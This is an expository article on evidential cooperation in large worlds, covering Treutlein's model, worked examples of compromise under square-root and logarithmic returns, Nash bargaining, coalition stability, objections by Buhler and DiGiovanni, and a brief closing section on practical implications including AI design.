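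An example from Treutlein's paper shows why the number of agents matters. Each agent can either produce 2 units of value for each of two value systems, or produce 3 for its own and nothing for the other. Half of all agents hold each set of values, and we assume that everyone makes the same choice. With only one other agent, Alice expects 4 units from compromising and 4.5 from not compromising. With ten others, she expects 22 from compromising and 18 from not compromising. Compromising means she gives up 1 unit in her own region but gains an expected 0.5 units from each other agent, so it is better when there are at least three others.

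Alice's link with any one stranger is probably weak, but defenders of ECL argue in the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that many weak links add up. If each of a million strangers independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing as she does because they reason alike, she almost certainly has between 900 and 1,100 partners. If instead there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of them are linked to her, and otherwise none are, she probably has no partners. The defenders think few people should hold this second view unless they are already very confident in causal decision theory (CDT).

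Thinking about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) can also break the correlation between two agents' decisions. If Bob resembles Alice in every way except that he has never considered compromising with distant agents, her decision to do so gives her little evidence about what he will do. Her partners are therefore mostly agents who have had much the same idea.

Some values can't be traded in this way. If Bob's people only want to eat ice cream themselves, Alice can do nothing for them. But when both sides care about distant places, each can lose very little by making the first concessions. Suppose that the value a region produces for an aim is the square root of the resources spent on it. If Alice moves 1% of her resources to Bob's aim, her own aim loses about 0.5%, while his gets 10% of what it would get from all her resources.

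Someone who follows CDT can accept all of this and still refuse to compromise. The philosopher William MacAskill and others have argued that even a little doubt about CDT should change her mind, because much more is at stake if evidential decision theory (EDT) is right. Suppose she thinks EDT has a 5% chance of being right, and that by compromising she would lose 1 unit of value if CDT is right but gain 1,000 if EDT is. Weighting each result by its probability, she expects to gain about 49 units. This assumes she can compare value across the two theories. Defenders of ECL are uncomfortable with acting on a theory one finds absurd, but they don't think the evidence justifies such confidence in CDT.

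### Treutlein's model

Treutlein treats each causally separate region as a player. A player's type covers its values and what it can do for each set of values. Players know their own type and have beliefs about the others. Let p(t′ | t) be the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player's being type t′. A plan α gives each type an action, and u_{t′,t}(α_{t′}) is the value that a player of type t′ then produces for type t. With n players, a player of type t expects

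EU_t(α) = u_{t,t}(α_t) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) · u_{t′,t}(α_{t′}),

where the sum runs over every type, including t. The first term is what the player does for its own values in its own region, and the rest is what it expects from everybody else.

To see when a compromise β is better than the default α, we can subtract EU_t(α) from EU_t(β). When n is very large, the first term hardly matters, and dividing by n − 1 doesn't change the sign. Type t therefore gains when

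Σ p(t′ | t) · [u_{t′,t}(β_{t′}) − u_{t′,t}(α_{t′})] > p(t | t) · [u_{t,t}(α_t) − u_{t,t}(β_t)],

where the sum now leaves out t itself. (The inequality in Treutlein's summary has α and β the other way round in the sum, apparently by mistake.) The left side is what type t expects to gain from other types' concessions. The right side is what it expects to lose because other players of its own type make concessions too. Alice's main cost is therefore what everyone who shares her values gives up along with her. If she is certain that everyone has her values, the left side is zero and she has nobody to trade with.

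The model assumes that value adds up across regions. That holds for someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but not for someone who wants high average happiness. It also assumes finitely many players who start from the same probabilities for the types, make a single decision and stick to it. Treutlein acknowledges that an infinite universe is the most likely kind to be large enough for ECL, and infinite totals are hard to compare. The total is infinite whether infinitely many copies of Alice gain $1 each or $2 each. According to the FAQ, every theory that adds up value in an infinite universe has this problem.

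### Two types with square-root returns

Suppose there are only two types, Alice's and Bob's. Each region has 1 unit of resources, and the value it produces for either type is the square root of what it spends on that type's values. Each type gives probability q to another region's having the other type. If every region spends a share x on the other type's values, Alice expects each other region to produce

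(1 − q)√(1 − x) + q√x

for her values. Without a compromise x is zero, and she expects 1 − q. The best compromise sets x at q²/((1 − q)² + q²), which raises this to √((1 − q)² + q²).

If the two types are equally likely, q is 1/2 and each region spends half its resources on each type's values. The expected value rises from 0.5 to about 0.707, a gain of 41%. If each type assigns the other a probability of only 1/4, each region spends 10% of its resources on the other type's values, and the expected value rises from 0.75 to about 0.79, a gain of 5%.

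Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly if returns are logarithmic. The last column illustrates this for regions that have 999 units each, where spending r units on a type's values produces log₁₀(1 + r).

| Probability of the other type | Share spent on the other type (square root) | Gain (square root) | Gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 80% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% | 22% |
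| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1/100 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.2% |

With square-root returns, Alice and Bob each need to expect the other type to be fairly common before the compromise is worth much effort. With logarithmic returns, they can still gain noticeably when each gives the other a probability of one in ten.

### Choosing one compromise among many

The two types in this example are mirror images, so one compromise stands out. Usually there are many possible compromises, and the agents have to coordinate on one.

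Agents who can never observe each other can waste value if each chooses a compromise that seems fair but the compromises don't match. Suppose Alice's region can convert value between her aims and Bob's at a rate of one to one, while Bob's region can gain 2 units for his aims by giving up 1 unit for hers. If Bob's region makes that trade and Alice's region shifts 1.5 units from his aims to hers, each side gains 0.5 units overall. Treutlein proves that if returns diminish smoothly, the agents can avoid this waste only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values.

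Agents who compromise by maximizing a weighted sum of their values still have to agree on the weights. Oesterheld suggested putting every agent's values on a common scale, for example by making their variance across the possible outcomes equal. But in one of Treutlein's examples, the first player can give up 1 to give the second player 3, and the second can do nothing in return. Their variances are already equal, so under this rule the first player should make the sacrifice, because the total rises by 2. She would do better by ignoring the compromise, and she probably will if nobody can hold her to it.

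Treutlein prefers a rule that starts from what each agent would have had anyway. The **Nash bargaining solution**, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the default. With two agents, if x is the outcome and d the default, it maximizes

(x_A − d_A)(x_B − d_B).

In his example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's values gain 1 from each unit that either region spends on them. Bob's gain √(2r) when a region spends r units on them, so he does better when the spending is spread over both regions. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. The table shows compromises in which both regions spend the same amount on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's.

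| Spent on Bob's values in each region | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1.85 | 1.3 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.31 | 0 |

Every row leaves both Alice and Bob at least as well off as before. Treutlein extends Spohn's theorem to agents who are uncertain about each other's types, and the extended theorem implies that every row is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash solution is the middle row, in which Alice spends 1.85 of her 10 units on Bob's values and Bob spends 3.15 of his 5 on hers.

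Treutlein thinks that distant agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution because several lines of reasoning lead to it. Four conditions are enough to determine it. No agent could do better without another doing worse, and the outcome doesn't depend on the scale each agent uses for its own values, on the order in which the agents are listed, or on whether options they wouldn't have chosen are removed. Economists have also studied bargainers who take turns making offers, with a small risk each time that the talks will collapse. As that risk shrinks, the result approaches the Nash solution.

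He also found far more papers linking the Nash solution to models of actual bargaining than linking its main rival, the **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution**, to such models. But he concedes that Nash is more famous and that his solution came first, so this is weak evidence about what Bob's economists would find natural. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the example, both regions would spend 2.02 on Bob's values, so Alice would gain 0.96 and Bob would gain 0.86.

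A mismatch between the two rules would do little harm here. If Alice follows the Nash solution and Bob follows the rival one, she gains 1.13 and he gains 0.77, which is better for both than not cooperating. A mismatch can do more harm when returns are constant. Suppose each has 1 unit, which produces 1 unit of value for whichever side it goes to. They get 1 each whether both keep their units or both give them away, but if Alice gives hers away and Bob keeps his, she gets nothing. The exact choice of compromise therefore matters most when returns don't diminish, which is also when the agents have least to gain from trading.

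### The default and the groups that might leave

Anyone applying the Nash solution needs to know what would happen without a compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10. If both would otherwise get nothing, the solution gives them $5 each. If Alice would otherwise have $4 and Bob nothing, she gets $7 and he gets $3.

The natural default is for everyone to pursue their own values. But bargaining theory also has a **threat point**, where each agent's default is whatever most improves its bargaining position, even if carrying it out would hurt both sides. Treutlein shows that starting from the threat point can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He is not sure whether threats can be ignored in ECL. Nobody can make one, but nobody can bargain either, and he still uses bargaining theory to predict what the agents will do.

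Agents may also disagree about what counts as doing nothing. In an example from the FAQ, a distant agent has a dollar that it can keep, give up so that we get $10, or keep while also giving us $1 at no cost to itself. We might regard the free dollar as ordinary behavior, while the other agent might consider it a concession. We would then disagree about how much it had done for us and how much we owed in return.

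With three or more types, some may gain by leaving the compromise. Suppose Alice's and Bob's types can together create gains worth 12, which all three types can divide in any way, and Carol's type can't contribute anything. The product of their gains is largest when each type gets 4, but Alice's and Bob's types could get 6 each without Carol's. Economists call an outcome **coalitionally stable** if no group can make all its members better off by leaving.

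Treutlein proves that in his model some stable compromise always exists if, when a group breaks away, the other agents respond in the way that is worst for it without wasting value of their own. If they go back to pursuing their own values instead, there may be no stable compromise. For example, Alice and Bob might cooperate by producing something they both like and Carol hates, leaving her worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He suggests a different default that would guarantee a stable compromise.

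Instability matters more for these agents than for people who can see which groups are forming. Alice would have to guess which group the agents like her had joined, and so whose values she should include. This gives her another coordination problem to solve without communicating.

### Partners who may share Alice's values

So far we have assumed that Alice knows what Bob values. In a 2023 essay, Jim Buhler accepts ECL in theory but argues that it should not change what people do. It would make a difference only if Alice had partners with different values, could find out what those values are and how common each is, and knew how to serve them. He thinks the second condition fails.

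Defenders of ECL hope to estimate those values by considering what evolved civilizations in general might want. Buhler replies that Alice's partners are not a random sample of civilizations. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, it is usually because they are related, and much more rarely because unrelated species evolved the same way. Similarly, if a distant agent's choices are linked to Alice's, the most likely reason is that it has a similar background, which would also have given it similar values. (Nobody beyond the horizon is related to Alice, but a region whose history happened to resemble hers would have the same effect.) Her partners would then either want what she wants, leaving nothing to trade, or have values she can't predict.

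Buhler also thinks these links are fragile. Alice's conclusions about ECL may depend on her mood or on who explained the idea to her, so even Alice before lunch may not be linked to Alice after lunch. He still expects her to be more closely linked to her earlier self than to a random stranger who accepts ECL. He has since said the essay may not reflect his current views.

This is more convincing if a link between two agents requires only that they share a few abstract habits of reasoning. Many unrelated civilizations could have developed those, just as many would have discovered arithmetic. If the agents have to resemble each other in hundreds of details, hardly any with different histories will qualify.

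DiGiovanni (2025) makes a related objection in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He therefore doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems, and thinks the same probably applies to much more advanced ones.

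Treutlein argues that the agents' beliefs about types can include doubts about similarity, so a weak link with Bob's type has the same effect as a low probability that Bob's type exists. In the square-root example, suppose the two types are equally common, and let r be the strength of Alice's link with an agent of Bob's type divided by the strength of her link with one of her own. The best compromise then multiplies the value that agents linked to her produce for her by √(1 + r²).

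| Link with Bob's type compared with her own (r) | Gain from the best compromise |
|---|---|
| Equally strong | 41% |
| One third as strong | 5% |
| One tenth as strong | 0.5% |
| One hundredth as strong | 0.005% |

A larger universe multiplies both what Alice gains from Bob's type and what she loses through her own, so the argument that many weak links add up doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection.

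A small compromise is still worth making at any value of r, because Alice gives up almost nothing with her first concessions. But she would have to estimate r to choose the right size of compromise. If she and everyone linked to her split their resources equally between the two types, she gains only if r is above about 0.41, and below that she does worse than if she had ignored ECL.

### Committing before knowing the details

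The defenders' main answer is that Alice can base her cooperation on a more abstract choice. She and Bob may have completely different options, but both can decide whether to commit to serving the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. That decision is similar for both of them, even if they later carry out the commitment in different ways. The defenders argue that this will work if many agents find the commitment a natural option, are able to make it, and are in similar enough positions when they consider it.

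This could weaken DiGiovanni's objection, because Alice's values have less influence on a general question than on a decision about her own resources. But it only helps if Alice can bind herself, and one critic points out that intending to do something doesn't make one's future self do it. Years later, Alice may have a specific opportunity to help other values while setting back her own. Her choice then is evidence of what others do with similar opportunities, but it may not be evidence of whether they made the original commitment. She could try to change her values gradually, for example by spending time with people who disagree with her, but the critic would be wary of making changes that are hard to reverse based on such a speculative argument.

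The defenders admit that other complications remain, such as links that may run in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's. The defenders tentatively think that Alice should help Carol. If Alice adopts the rule "help the agent whose choice is evidence about mine", Bob is likely to adopt it too, and for him that agent is Alice. If she helped Bob, the same reasoning would lead Bob to help Carol, and Alice would get nothing.

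If a distant civilization already knows exactly what Alice will do, its own choice gives it no further evidence about hers, so it loses this reason to help her. Some defenders therefore want to make commitments early, before they or their successors learn too much about other civilizations.

Another objection is that Alice's choice may be linked to events she can't imagine, with effects that could be enormously good or bad. Defenders of ECL reply that any such links exist whether or not she follows it, so they give her no special reason to avoid it. This reply seems right, but it doesn't help her decide which values to serve.

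### What ECL would change in practice

Defenders of ECL don't think people should try to work out the exact compromise now. They recommend actions that agents with many different values would welcome and that only slightly set back one's own values, such as taking a more pluralistic view of morality. ECL could also weaken the case for campaigning for one's own moral views. If Alice campaigns for hers, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

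Their most specific recommendation is to make powerful AI systems willing to cooperate in this way with agents that have other values, even if the systems' makers fail to give them the intended values. They accept that this could take effort away from alignment, the work of preventing that failure. A commenter on the FAQ argued that people are unlikely to solve decision theory in time to build a particular theory into such systems. The commenter would rather make the systems good enough at philosophy to settle the question themselves.

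Estimates of how much this matters are mostly guesses. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden thinks ECL strengthens the case for working on AI systems that benefit other value systems by a factor of 1.5 to 10. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, guessed that knowing everything relevant about ECL would be worth 5–10% as much as knowing everything relevant about alignment, but later thought some of the numbers behind this guess were too low.

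Oesterheld estimates that following ECL is worth as much to him as multiplying his resources, and those of the linked agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. In the square-root example, the best compromise is worth as much to Alice as multiplying her type's resources by 1 + r², where r is the strength of her link with Bob's type relative to her link with her own. Reaching even 1.5 would require an r of about 0.7. More value systems or faster diminishing returns would lower that requirement, but if DiGiovanni is right about how weak these links are, Oesterheld's estimate is probably much too high.

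The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organization, and its predecessor did some of the work on ECL. CLR says in its *Overview* of that work that ECL is not currently a research priority.
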